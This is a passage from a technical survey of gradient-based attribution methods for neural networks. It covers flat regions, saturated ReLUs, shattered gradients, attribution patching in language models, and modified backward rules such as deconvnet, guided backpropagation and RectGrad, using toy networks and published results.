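# Modified backpropagation for attribution in flat regions of neural networks, and its dependence on architecture

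## Attribution, backpropagation and flat regions

An attribution is a set of scores that measure how much each of a neural network's input features contributed to one of its outputs. In an image classifier, the features are pixels and the output is usually the score of a single class, such as "dog". In a language model, the features are words or pieces of words. If a network diagnoses disease from retinal scans, a doctor could use an attribution to see which part of a scan led to a diagnosis, and a developer could use one to discover that the network relies on something it should not.

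Attribution usually starts from the gradient, which measures how fast the output changes when a feature changes slightly. Backpropagation, which is also used to train networks, computes the gradient in a single pass from the output back to the input. But where the output is locally flat, the gradient is zero, so every feature scores zero, including features the output clearly depends on. Researchers have therefore modified the backward pass in several different ways to get usable scores in flat regions. Most of these modifications assume particular layers or activation functions, so a rule that works on one architecture may be useless or undefined on another.

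A network takes an input x = (x1, ..., xN) and produces outputs S1, ..., SC. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, define an attribution for a chosen output Sc as a list of N numbers R1, ..., RN, where Ri is the contribution of xi to Sc. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, add a baseline, which is a neutral reference input such as an all-black image. Their reason is that people who blame an outcome on a cause implicitly compare that outcome with what would have happened without the cause.

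That comparison suggests getting the scores directly, by removing one feature at a time, running the network again and recording the change. This is slow because each feature needs its own run, and Ancona and colleagues cite a method of this kind that can take hours on a single image. Backpropagation computes all N scores at once.

### Gradients and the ReLU gate

For a linear model, S = w1x1 + ... + wNxN + b, each weight shows how strongly its feature affects the output. A deep network is not linear, but a linear function approximates it near any input. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used this approximation to rank the pixels of an image. They took the derivative of a class score with respect to each pixel and treated these derivatives as the weights of the local linear model. A small change to a pixel with a large derivative, positive or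 negative, changes the score a lot. They plotted the magnitudes of the derivatives as an image, which they called a saliency map.

Backpropagation finds the derivatives by multiplying local slopes. A typical unit j computes a weighted sum of the units below it, zj = Σ wji xi + bj, and applies an activation function f to get its output, xj = f(zj). The slope of xj with respect to xi is the weight times the slope of the activation, wji · f′(zj). The derivative of the final output with respect to an input is the product of these slopes along a path between them, summed over all such paths. The backward pass computes this layer by layer. At each layer it holds one number per unit, the backward signal, which it multiplies by the local slopes and adds up to get the signals for the layer below.

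The most common activation in the networks discussed here is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), ReLU(z) = max(0, z). Its slope is 1 when z is positive and 0 when z is negative. At exactly z = 0 the slope is undefined, and software usually sets it to 0. In the backward pass a ReLU therefore acts as a gate: it multiplies the signal by 1 if the unit was on during the forward pass and by 0 if it was off. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020), in *When Explanations Lie*, write the whole gradient of the k-th output of an n-layer ReLU network as one product,

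gradient = W1ᵀM1 · W2ᵀM2 · ... · WnᵀMn · vk.

Here Wl holds the weights of layer l (with the constants bj folded in), Ml is a diagonal matrix of gates, and vk is a vector that selects the output of interest. A closed gate removes every path through its unit. If every path from a feature to the output contains a closed gate, the gradient for that feature is exactly zero, whatever the weights are.

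Within a region of inputs where no gate switches, a ReLU network is linear, so its gradient is constant. A flat region is a set of inputs over which the output does not change, so the gradient there is zero. Other activations, such as sigmoid and tanh, produce nearly flat regions because they level off at high and low inputs. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) gives a smooth example, f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x), which rises by about 0.993 between x = 0 and x = 1 but has a slope of only about 0.034 at x = 1.

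A popular variant is gradient times input, which scores feature i as xi · ∂Sc/∂xi. The gradient measures how the output responds to small changes in the input, while gradient times input attempts to divide the current output among the features. Ancona and colleagues illustrate the difference with a toy investment model in which capital after ten years is C = 1.05x1 + 10x2. The gradient is (1.05, 10), so the next dollar should go into the second investment. But if someone has put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, gradient times input gives $105,000 and $10,000, so the first investment accounts for most of the final $115,000.

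Gradient times input divides the output among the features exactly for a linear model without a constant term, but only approximately for a deep network. Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016), in *Not Just A Black Box*, describe it as a first-order approximation of how the output would change if the feature were set to zero. The estimate extends the local slope to a feature value of zero, so it is zero wherever the gradient is zero, even if setting the feature to zero would change the output.

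### Two example networks

Two small networks show what can go wrong. Each has two inputs, i1 and i2, and a single ReLU. For both, the input of interest is i1 = i2 = 1 and the reference input is (0, 0).

| | Network A (saturated) | Network B (silent) |
|---|---|---|
| Function | y = 1 − ReLU(1 − i1 − i2) | y = ReLU(i1 + i2 − 3) |
| Value entering the ReLU at (0, 0) | 1 | −3 |
| Value entering the ReLU at (1, 1) | −1 | −1 |
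| Output at (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Output at (1, 1) | 1 | 0 |
| Output at (1, 1) after setting one input to 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Gradient at (1, 1) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Gradient times input at (1, 1) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |

Network A comes from *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017). At (0, 0), its hidden unit receives 1 and outputs 1, so the network's output is 1 − 1 = 0. At (1, 1), the unit receives 1 − 1 − 1 = −1 and outputs 0, so the network's output rises to 1. In the backward pass at (1, 1), the slope of y with respect to the hidden unit is −1, the gate is 0, and the slope of the unit's weighted sum with respect to either input is −1. The slope of y with respect to either input is therefore (−1) · 0 · (−1) = 0.

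Taking a larger step with one input at a time does not help. If i1 drops to 0 while i2 stays at 1, the hidden unit receives exactly 0 and remains off, so y is still 1. The same holds for i2 by symmetry. The function can also be written as y = min(1, i1 + i2), which is a logical OR for inputs of 0 or 1, so y falls only if both inputs are removed. Removing features one at a time and taking the gradient therefore both assign zero to two inputs that together moved the output from 0 to 1.

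Sundararajan and colleagues discuss the one-input version, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), with reference 0 and input 2. The output rises from 0 at the reference to 1 at the input, but the gradient at the input is zero. They regard this as disqualifying, because they argue that a feature must receive a nonzero score if it is the only one that differs from the reference and the output differs too. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) uses the same example at the same point, but attributes the whole output of 1 to the leading constant in the formula, which is a bias of the network, and nothing to x. It also makes the fair objection that scores calculated with a reference depend on which reference one picks.

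The bias account correctly describes the function near x = 2, where the function is constant at 1. But it leaves out that the input put the network in that flat region, which seems to be the fact that matters to someone who wants to know why the output is 1 and not 0. *Gradients of Counterfactuals* (2016) reports similar flattening beyond toy functions, in the large image classifier Inception.

Network B is a single ReLU with a threshold of 3. At (1, 1) it receives 1 + 1 − 3 = −1, so it is off and its output is 0. The gradient for each input is the gate times the weight, 0 · 1 = 0, as in Network A. Network B differs from Network A on the straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), where the value entering the ReLU rises from −3 to −1 and never reaches zero. The output and the gradient are therefore 0 along the whole line, so methods such as integrated gradients, which add up gradients along it,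 get a sum of 0.

Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, consider ReLU(x1 + x2 − 2), a network similar to Network B, at the point (0, 0). The output and gradient are both zero there, although moving to (2.1, 0) would raise the output to 0.1. Pramanik et al. count the zero attribution scores as a failure because the inputs influence the function nearby.

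Whether a zero gradient is a failure depends on what one wants to know. In Network A, the inputs changed the output by 1 relative to the reference, but the gradient does not reflect this. Since i1 and i2 play identical roles, the obvious attribution divides that change equally between them. In Network B, the output at (1, 1) is the same as at (0, 0), so zero is a good attribution for each input. The zero gradient does not show that if i1 and i2 kept growing, their sum would pass 3 and the output would start to rise. That information is useful to someone searching for an input that switches the unit on, but it is not a share of the present output. Searching for inputs that raise the output further would be pointless in Network A, because y can never exceed 1.

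In both networks, the ReLU receives −1 and outputs 0, so a backward rule that depends only on its current input and output cannot distinguish the two cases. The units differ at the reference input, where the one in Network A was on and the one in Network B was already off. Shrikumar and colleagues pointed out in 2016 that a ReLU that does not fire can still carry information. In their example, a hidden unit's inactivity is informative because the unit was active at the reference. Its value falls from 2 there to 0 at the actual input, which lowers the output from 0.5 to 0.1, yet the gradients are all zero.

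### What a modified backward pass can change

Attribution methods can modify different parts of the product of weights and gates above. Ancona and colleagues observe that several methods keep the chain rule and only replace the slope f′(z) at each activation with another function g(z). Other methods change other factors, and together these methods change four things.

The first is the gate, which normally closes if the unit was off in the forward pass. It can instead stay open or close according to another criterion, such as the sign of the backward signal. The second is the weight matrix used in the backward pass. It can be replaced, for instance by one estimated from the data or one that keeps only positive contributions, without changing the forward pass. The third is the slope f′(z), which can be replaced by the finite difference (f(z) − f(z0)) / (z − z0), where z0 is the value entering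 the activation at the reference input.

The fourth option, treating some layers as constant, is used mainly in transformers, the architecture behind current language models. Their layers often multiply a signal by a factor that depends on the input, such as an attention weight. If u = s(x) · x, the true derivative is s(x) + s′(x) · x. Treating s as a fixed number leaves only s(x). Closed ReLUs are usually not the reason for doing this, though the softmax function that produces attention weights can also have slopes near zero.

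Of the four, only a change to the gate or the slope can carry a signal past a ReLU that is off, because if one factor in a product is zero, replacing the others does nothing. New backward weights can still alter the scores substantially in a real network, where many paths remain open, but in Networks A and B every path runs through the only ReLU.

### Conservation, implementation invariance and class sensitivity

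Getting a nonzero number is not hard, and it proves little. Three properties help to judge whether the number means anything.

Conservation requires the attributions to add up to the output, or to the output's change from its value at the reference input. Sundararajan and colleagues call the second form completeness, and Shrikumar and colleagues call it summation-to-delta. The plain gradient and gradient times input both fail this requirement in Network A, where the scores should sum to 1, but meet it in Network B, where they should sum to 0. Conservation constrains only the total, so a method can satisfy it and still divide the total badly among the inputs.

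Implementation invariance requires that two networks which compute the same function receive the same attributions. The gradient satisfies this because a derivative depends only on the function, but modified rules often violate it. For example, y = (i1 + i2) − ReLU(i1 + i2 − 1) gives the same output as Network A for every input, but its ReLU is on at (1, 1). The gradient is again zero, because two open paths contribute +1 and −1, which cancel. A rule that treats closed gates differently from the gradient changes the scores for Network A but not for the second version, which has no closed gate at this input. Sundararajan and colleagues consider such differences undesirable, since training can produce either version depending on something as incidental as the random starting weights.

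An attribution method is class-sensitive if its attribution for an input changes when a different class is explained. For a photograph of a cat beside a dog, the map for "cat" should differ from the map for "dog". In *CASE*, Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025) tested widely used saliency methods on convolutional image classifiers and found that many produced nearly the same map for different classes.

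## Evidence that plain gradients mislead

Researchers criticize the gradient as an attribution for three reasons. It can vanish, so every feature scores about zero. It can be noisy, so two almost identical inputs get very different scores. It can also be large for features the network does not use. All three problems produce a poor saliency map, so they are easy to confuse, but a rule that fixes one may not fix the others.

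### Flat outputs in image classifiers

*Gradients of Counterfactuals* measured flattening in Inception by multiplying every pixel of a photograph by a factor α and raising α from 0 (a black image) to 1 (the original photograph). The probability of the top class levelled off as α rose for all 30 randomly chosen images, and by about α = 0.2 for most of them. The last layer, a softmax that turns scores into probabilities, could cause some flattening by itself, but the scores before the softmax and the activations of intermediate layers levelled off too.

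The same paper examined one photograph, which the network classified as a reflex camera with probability 0.9938. Most of the pixels with large gradients lay to the left of the camera or above it. When the researchers blacked out these areas, the probability rose slightly, to 0.9966, so the prediction did not depend on them. This is only one image, but the researchers report that gradients often missed the relevant pixels in others. The problem differs from vanishing gradients because, although the gradients were small, the map was misleading because the larger ones were mostly on irrelevant pixels.

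Gradients can be substantial even where the output is nearly flat. In *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients*, Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020) followed the class score along a straight line from a neutral image to the actual one, and split the line where the score had completed 90% of its rise. For the classifier Inception-v3, the split came 28% of the way along the line (α = 0.28) on average over 2,500 images, so the score was nearly constant for almost three quarters of the line. They summed the gradients separately over the rising and flat parts, and multiplied each sum by the change in the input to get that part's attribution. The attribution from the flat part was about 2.5 times as large as that from the rising part. For two other classifiers, ResNet-50 and VGG-19, the ratios were 1.8 and 1.7.

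This is possible because the score's rate of change along the line is Σ (xi − ri) · ∂S/∂xi, where r is the neutral image, and large positive and negative terms in this sum can cancel. The score is then constant along the line but would still change if the image moved in another direction, so a flat stretch of a line need not lie in a flat region.

But the gradients from the flat part were worse. Miglani and colleagues ranked pixels by each attribution, deleted them from the top of the ranking and then from the bottom, and measured the area between the two resulting curves of the class score. A larger area means a better ranking. In Inception-v3 the area was 0.284 for the rising part and 0.157 for the flat part, and it was also smaller for the flat part in the other two classifiers. The flat-part attributions also changed more when the researchers added slight noise to the image. So in these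 classifiers, the gradients in the flat part are mostly poor rather than zero. Saturation probably also depends on the data, since it seems to be uncommon in networks trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits.

### LSTMs built by hand

Nobody knows exactly which pixels a trained classifier relies on, which makes any test of its saliency maps indirect. Hao (2020), in *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs*, avoided the problem by setting the weights of four networks by hand, so that their workings were known in advance. An LSTM is a network that reads a sequence one symbol at a time and keeps a memory c, which it updates as

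c(t) = f(t) · c(t−1) + i(t) · g(t).

Here g(t) is the new content, and f(t) and i(t) are multipliers between 0 and 1 that determine how much old memory to keep and how much new content to add. (They are also known as gates, but they act in the forward pass and have nothing to do with the ReLU gates above.)

The simplest of the four networks decides whether a string has more a's than b's. Its multipliers are almost exactly 1, and g(t) is tanh(u) for an a and −tanh(u) for a b, so the memory is a counter that rises by v = tanh(u) for each a and falls by v for each b. The parameter u controls saturation. The slope of the step with respect to its input is u(1 − v²), which is 0.44 at u = 0.7, about 0.005 at u = 4 and about 0.000004 at u = 8. Between u = 4 and u = 8, the step only grows from 0.999 to 1.000, so the network's behavior barely changes while its gradient almost vanishes.

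Hao varied u in a larger counter network, which detects whether a string contains ab, bc, cd or dc, possibly with other letters in between. For the string accb, the a and the b should get the credit, but at u = 8, gradient times input returned an all-zero map. Integrated gradients, with an all-zero reference input, still gave nonzero scores at u = 64, because the line from the reference to the input crosses the steep part of the tanh curve near zero. But the maps looked different at u = 8, 16 and 64, although the three networks classify every string identically and their values of v differ by less than 0.001.

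Layer-wise relevance propagation passes the output score backward and divides it among units in proportion to what each contributed. It gave blank scores for a different reason. After a stretch with equally many a's and b's, the counter is at zero, and a unit with value zero receives no relevance to pass on. Hao tested this explanation with a second parameter, m, which sets the multipliers to σ(m), where σ is the sigmoid function. At a low m, the memory leaks a little, so the counter does not return exactly to zero. Over 1,000 random strings, the share with blank scores for such stretches rose from 0.2% at m = 4 to 42.1% at m = 8 and 99.8% at m = 12. The network already classified perfectly at m = 7.

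For the subsequence task, Hao also built a network that imitates a finite automaton, a machine that moves between a fixed set of states as it reads. It gives the same answers as the counter network but stores information differently. Hao compared the methods by repeatedly deleting the highest-scoring symbol until the string contained none of the four subsequences. The table shows the average percentage of the string deleted, so lower is better.

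| Method | Counter network | Automaton network |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 42.7 | 42.7 |
| Integrated gradients | 47.5 | 94.9 |
| Removing one symbol at a time | 61.8 | 52.6 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 64.3 | 96.0 |
| Gradient times input | 65.7 | 96.0 |
| Gradient | 97.8 | 96.0 |
| Random order | 96.1 | 96.1 |

On the automaton network, every method that uses a backward pass performed at about chance level. The gradient, gradient times input and relevance propagation each gave a nonzero score only to the last symbol. Vanishing gradients do not explain the plain gradient's failure on the counter network, because gradient times input uses the same derivatives and did much better there.

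The fourth network reads brackets and predicts which closing bracket must come next. It multiplies the input to one of its tanh functions by 50 and by growing powers of 2, which heavily saturates the tanh. The gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients all returned zero for every example shown, while relevance propagation highlighted the matching bracket whenever there was one. The zeros from integrated gradients are probably a numerical failure. Exact integrated gradients add up to the change in output from the reference, but here the output changes over such a short part of the path from the reference to the input that a sum over a limited number of points can easily miss it.

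Hao's networks prove that gradients can vanish completely in a network that solves its task perfectly. These examples don't show how often this happens, because training rarely produces weights this extreme.

### Shattered gradients

Noise has a separate cause. Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017), in *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, studied untrained ReLU networks with random weights. Their smallest example maps one number to another and has 200 ReLUs in each layer. They computed its gradient at 256 evenly spaced inputs between −2 and 2. With one hidden layer, the gradient changed gradually from one input to the next, like a random walk. With 24 layers, it resembled white noise, in which neighboring values are uncorrelated.

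The gradients at two inputs become less correlated with depth because they share a smaller fraction of their paths. Each gradient is a sum over the paths on which every ReLU is on. Suppose that each input turns on half of the units in each layer, and that a quarter of the units in each layer are on for both inputs. Then half of the units that are on for one input are also on for the other, so a path through L layers that is open for one input has a 1/2^L chance of being open for both. Balduzzi and colleagues prove that under these assumptions the correlation between the two gradients is also 1/2^L, which is about one in 17 million for 24 layers.

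By the same theorem, the gradient's variance does not shrink with depth. A shattered gradient has a normal size, but it changes so fast between inputs that it describes only a tiny neighborhood. Saturation is nearly the opposite, as in Network A, where the gradient stays at zero at and around (1, 1). Sarpong and Commey call shattering a stronger failure than saturation, but the theorem better fits the view of Balduzzi and colleagues that shattering is independent of vanishing gradients.

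The severity of the problem depends on the architecture. Residual networks have skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output, so some paths bypass the ReLUs. With the usual normalization, the correlation in these networks falls only as 1/√L. For 100 layers with suitably scaled connections, the theory predicts a correlation of 0.7. These results are for untrained networks. Balduzzi and colleagues expect shattering to decrease during training, so shattering explains at most part of the noise in maps from trained classifiers.

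Smooth attribution maps may warrant caution. A backward pass that kept every ReLU gate open would multiply the same weights for every input, so its signal would contain neither noise nor information about the input.

### Large gradients on the wrong features

Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, tested whether pixels with larger gradients matter more for the prediction. They ranked the pixels of each image by the magnitude of the gradient of a trained classifier's score for the predicted class. They then made two copies of the dataset, one with only the top k% of pixels in each image and one with only the bottom k%, and set the remaining pixels to zero. They trained a new network on each copy. Their measure, DiffROAR, is the test accuracy of the first network minus that of the second. A random ranking gives zero on average, and a negative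 value means the pixels with the smallest gradients were more informative than those with the largest.

For small fully connected networks, DiffROAR was positive on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, but often no better than for a random ranking on Fashion MNIST, a set of clothing images. For residual networks on CIFAR-10 and a ten-class version of ImageNet, DiffROAR was negative whenever k was below 40%. Adversarially trained networks, which are trained on images altered slightly to cause mistakes and so become robust to small changes, did much better. Their DiffROAR was clearly positive on all four datasets, and stronger adversarial training raised it further.

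*Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* raises a known objection to tests of this kind, which is that a retrained network may pick up information that the original network ignored. A negative DiffROAR could then reflect the images rather than the classifier under study.

Shah and colleagues' second experiment does not have this weakness. Each image in their BlockMNIST dataset has two blocks, one above the other in random order. One block shows a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class, and the other shows a square pattern that is the same for both classes. The trained networks reached 99.99% accuracy, and their predictions almost never changed when the researchers set the uninformative block to zero, so the networks were using the digit. Yet the gradients of standard networks highlighted both blocks, while those of adversarially trained networks highlighted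 only the digit.

Shah and colleagues suspected that the gradient was marking places where the digit appears in other images, which they call feature leakage. To check, they made a version of the dataset in which the digit is always at the top. The gradients of standard networks then highlighted the digit and not the pattern. They also proved a theorem for a simplified dataset in which each input has d blocks, and one of the first d/2 contains the signal. For a ReLU network with one very wide hidden layer, there is a classifier that separates the classes by the widest margin and whose gradient is equally large on all of the first d/2 blocks and zero on the others. This gradient identifies the blocks that can contain the signal, but not the one that contains it in a given input.

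These gradients are all nonzero, so gates blocking the signal do not explain the problem. In the simplest version of the theorem's dataset, the other blocks contain only zeros, so gradient times input would remove the leaked scores. It would not remove them in BlockMNIST, because the uninformative block contains its own pattern. Even a linear model's gradient can mislead in a related way, because the weights that detect a pattern need not match it.

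### The case for the local answer

One can also read the BlockMNIST result as the gradient correctly measuring sensitivity to small changes, since the output might well change if someone began to draw a digit in the uninformative block. Likewise, a zero gradient correctly describes the effect of small changes and is wrong only if taken to show where the output came from.

*Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* proves that no saliency map with one score per feature can, in general, meet both of two requirements. The first is that the map stays the same within a region where the network is linear, because the function's coefficients do. The second is that the output can be recovered from the map and the input. A linear function of D features has D weights and a constant, and D scores are too few to represent D + 1 numbers.

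Integrated gradients meet the second requirement but violate the first. The paper gives the example of a function that equals x1 + 3x2 when both inputs are at most 1, and 3x1 + x2 when both are above 1. With (0, 0) as the reference, integrated gradients give (2.5, 3.5) at the point (1.5, 1.5) and (10, 6) at (4, 4). The ranking of the two inputs flips, although the gradient is (3, 1) at both points. The paper calls this counter-intuitive. It seems less so if the scores are meant to describe how the output rose from zero, since most of the path to (1.5, 1.5) lies in the region where x2 has the larger weight.

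The paper's own solution is to give scores to the biases as well, which are the constants added inside the network. For any ReLU network,

f(x) = Σ xi · ∂f/∂xi + Σ bj · ∂f/∂bj,

where the second sum runs over all biases. In Network A at (1, 1), the only nonzero term is the one for the leading constant, as in the one-input version above. In Network B, every term is zero, as is the output. The formula also implies that a ReLU network without biases cannot have a zero gradient where its output is nonzero, so complete saturation of the kind in Network A requires a bias somewhere.

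FullGrad, the practical version of the method, relies on convolutional layers to turn the bias scores into a picture, because each bias in these layers acts at every position of an image-like grid. It multiplies the biases by their gradients at each position, takes magnitudes, stretches the results to the size of the image and adds them to the map of gradient times input. A fully connected layer has no such grid, so there is no comparable way to trace its biases back to the input.

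Comparing an input with a distant reference also causes practical problems. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) compared a local gradient method for language models with a version that averages gradients over a path, as integrated gradients do. The early part of the path consists of inputs unlike any real text, and the gradients there are large enough to dominate the average.

### Current models with smooth activations

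Most of this evidence comes from older networks. Current language models mostly use the smooth activations GELU and SiLU. SiLU(z) = z · σ(z), for example, has a slope of exactly zero only at one point, near z = −1.28, but the slope is about −0.03 at z = −5 and approaches zero as z falls further. Pramanik and colleagues make the same argument with another smooth function, log(1 + e^z). Its slope at z = −5 is only 0.007, but its output grows from 0.007 to 0.69 if z rises to 0.

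There seems to be no published measurement from 2025 or 2026 of how often gradients vanish in such models, only indirect evidence. Lomeli, Douze and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastic activations*, found that over 90% of the activations in some of their language models were exactly zero when run with ReLU, whereas SiLU does not produce this sparsity. Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, note that models such as Llama 3 and Gemma 3 have no strictly zero activations but many that are close to zero. These models multiply one signal by the activation of another, so an activation near zero almost blocks the path through the signal it multiplies. Skip connections provide other paths, though, and neither paper measures gradients. *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* (2026) measures gradients in four models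 with 7 to 9 billion parameters and reports that they concentrate on the first token of a text, but it does not report how many are near zero.

Better evidence comes from research on which internal components of a model cause a behavior. Activation patching replaces one component's activation with its value on a different input and records how the output changes. Attribution patching estimates that change by multiplying the gradient by the difference in activation, the same approximation that gradient times input makes at the input layer. The difference between the estimated and recorded changes therefore directly measures the gradient's error.

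Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, measured the error in gradient estimates of components' effects in models with 124 million to 9 billion parameters. For the five components with the largest true effects, the average error was between 7% and 69% of the range of true effects across 14 combinations of model and task. For Llama-3.1-8B, it was about 20% when the model had to complete a sentence with the right name and 53% when it had to recall a fact. In GPT-2, the estimate for one attention head, a component that moves information between words, was 4.4 times too small, which dropped the head from 7th to 27th place in the ranking.

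Zhang and Wang trace most of the error to how the rest of the network responds to the change. The curvature of the activation function at the component itself had almost no correlation (0.04) with the curvature of the output, and a correction based on the activation function's curvature made the estimates far worse. A correction that uses the curvature of the whole network reduced the error for Llama-3.1-8B on names from 20% to 8%, but on facts only from 53% to 51%, so curvature at the starting point cannot explain all of the error. These results are evidence against repairing the slope at one component. Zhang and Wang did not test rules that change the slope at every activation during the backward pass, so such rules could still work.

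Vanishing gradients seem to be the problem in some places. *AtP* (2024) found that attribution patching missed many important components that feed into the softmax of an attention layer, where the slope is close to zero if one word already receives nearly all the attention. Recomputing the attention weights instead of using their slope recovered many of these components. Attention can also compensate for a removed component, which is a separate source of error. *EAP-GP* (2025) gives saturation as the cause of errors in finding circuits. On a task about capital cities, circuits that kept 0.8% of the model's connections scored 44% when the researchers chose the connections by plain gradients and 75% when they averaged gradients along a path. On subject–verb agreement, the same comparison gave 90% and 94%.

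Researchers had suspected layer normalization, which rescales activations, as a cause, but it appears to matter less. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) removed it from GPT-2, and the gradient estimates were about as inaccurate as before. The size of the error also differs a lot between models. For π0.5, a robot-control model, *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) found no significant correlation between gradient estimates and measured effects (r = 0.089). The estimates were reasonably good in early layers for most kinds of input change, but increasingly too small in later layers.

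## Deconvnet, guided backpropagation and RectGrad

Deconvnet, guided backpropagation and RectGrad keep the network's own weights in the backward pass, as the gradient does, and change only the condition for passing a signal back through a ReLU. They were designed to produce clearer pictures than the gradient. At the usual settings, only deconvnet passes a signal back through a ReLU that is off.

### The rules at a ReLU

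Deconvnet, short for "deconvolutional network", is the oldest of the three methods. Zeiler and Fergus (2013) used it in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* to see which pattern in an image had activated a particular unit. They ran the image through the network, set every other activation in the unit's layer to zero and sent the remaining activation back down to the pixels. Max-pooling layers keep only the largest value in each small window, so Zeiler and Fergus recorded the position of each maximum in the forward pass and returned the signal to that position. At each ReLU, they applied a ReLU to the backward signal, reasoning that forward activations are never negative, so their reconstructions should not be negative either. Simonyan and colleagues soon pointed out that ordinary gradient backpropagation treats convolutions and pooling in the same way, so the two methods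 differ only at the ReLU.

Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues developed guided backpropagation after deconvnet failed on one of their networks. In *Striving for Simplicity* (2014), they trained an image classifier without max-pooling, which left no pooling positions to record, and deconvnet produced no recognizable structure for its higher layers. They therefore combined the two conditions, so that a signal passes only if the unit was on and the signal is positive. They wanted to exclude negative signals because these belong to units that reduce the activation under study. As *Automatic Photo Orientation Detection with Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) explains, a pixel then stands out only if every ReLU is on and every local slope is positive along at least one path from that pixel to the output.

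RectGrad (short for "rectified gradient") replaces these yes-or-no conditions with a threshold. In the table, z is the ReLU's input in the forward pass, a = max(0, z) is its output, R is the backward signal from the layer above, and τ ≥ 0 is the threshold. The last two columns give the scores of i1 and i2 at (1, 1).

| Method | R passes if | Network A (z = −1, R = −1) | Network B (z = −1, R = 1) |
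|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | z > 0 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Deconvnet | R > 0 | (0, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Guided backpropagation | z > 0 and R > 0 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| RectGrad | a · R > τ | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |

In Network B, the ReLU is off, but the signal arriving from the output is 1. Deconvnet ignores z, so it passes the 1 on, and multiplying by the weights gives each input a score of 1. These scores violate conservation, because the output is 0 both at this input and at the reference input, but they correctly show that the unit would switch on if the inputs grew enough. These scores depend on starting the backward pass with 1, as for a gradient. Zeiler and Fergus started with the unit's activation, which is 0 in Network B, so their original procedure would return zeros.

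In Network A, the ReLU feeds into the output with a weight of −1, so the signal arriving at it is −1 and deconvnet blocks it. The same happens whenever inputs raise the output by switching off a unit that lowers it, because such a unit receives a negative signal. Deconvnet therefore passes signals through some inactive ReLUs, but not in the standard case of saturation.

If Network A's function is instead written as y = (i1 + i2) − ReLU(i1 + i2 − 1), the ReLU is on at (1, 1) and receives a signal of −1, which all three modified rules block. Only the direct path from the inputs remains, so each input scores 1. The modified rules therefore give (0, 0) for one version of the function and (1, 1) for the other, which violates implementation invariance. Neither pair adds up to the output's change of 1. The example also shows that blocking more signals can turn a zero gradient into a nonzero score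 if the zero came from paths that cancelled.

### RectGrad's case against open gates

Kim, Seo and colleagues (2019) proposed RectGrad in *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?*. They argue that saliency maps are noisy because too many ReLUs are active, which is almost the opposite problem to saturation. In their account, a trained network does not filter out irrelevant features during the forward pass, so these features activate ReLUs and the gradient flows back to them.

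To test this, they covered the upper left corner of every training image in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with the same 10 × 10 patch of random pixels. The patch cannot help distinguish the classes. A network trained on these images reached 73.1% accuracy, against 74.6% without the patch. Yet the network's gradient was clearly nonzero on the patch. So the gradient can mark a useless feature, though it may still describe local sensitivity correctly. Since the patch never varied during training, training did not teach the network to ignore changes to it.

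In a second test, Kim and colleagues separated the object from the background in 100 images and deleted activations from intermediate layers. Deleting those on the object reduced the correct class's lead over the runner-up much more than deleting those on the background. But the layers seemed to keep background and object features about equally often. The diagnosis depends most on this last observation, which they based on looking at pictures of the activations, leaving the counting to later work.

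RectGrad multiplies each unit's activation by its backward signal, as gradient times input does for pixels, and passes the signal only through units with a high product. Suppose four units have activations 3, 2, 1 and 0, and the output is their sum weighted by 1, 10, −100 and 1,000. The weights are the backward signals, so the products are 3, 20, −100 and 0. If only one unit may pass its signal, RectGrad selects the second. Selecting by activation alone would pick the first, and selecting by signal alone would pick the fourth, which contributes nothing to the output.

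The threshold τ is a percentile q of the products in each layer, and the final scores are the backward signal times the input, with negative values set to zero. Kim and colleagues prove that RectGrad with τ = 0 is the same as guided backpropagation times input. On ImageNet photographs of butterflies, the maps were incomprehensible at q = 0 and hardly changed between q = 20 and q = 80, probably because most activations are zero and so τ is about zero there. Above q = 95, only details such as the spots on a wing remained. The maps at q = 0 were probably poor because, at very low percentiles, RectGrad also passes the signal back through units that are off. The lowest product in a layer is usually negative, and a unit that is off has a product of 0, which exceeds a negative threshold.

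Kim and colleagues also compared methods by replacing 10% to 90% of the pixels in CIFAR-10 images with a constant and retraining the network. When they replaced the highest-ranked pixels, the area under the accuracy curve (lower is better) was 0.539 for RectGrad, 0.541 for gradient times input, 0.550 for guided backpropagation and 0.556 for a random order. When they replaced the lowest-ranked pixels, the area above the curve (again, lower is better) was 0.338 for RectGrad, 0.427 for guided backpropagation and 0.444 for a random order. So RectGrad was good at finding pixels the classifier can do without, but hardly better than gradient times input at finding the most important ones. The usual objection to retraining also applies here.

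### Why the maps resemble the image

Guided backpropagation and deconvnet produce maps in which the photographed object is easy to recognize, but the maps hardly change when a different class is explained. In *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) explain both facts by arguing that these methods partly reconstruct the input image, and that the reconstruction has little to do with the network's decision.

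Their proof concerns an untrained network with one convolutional layer, a ReLU and a fully connected output layer. The score of class k is

fk(x) = Σi Σj Vijk · ReLU(wi · yj),

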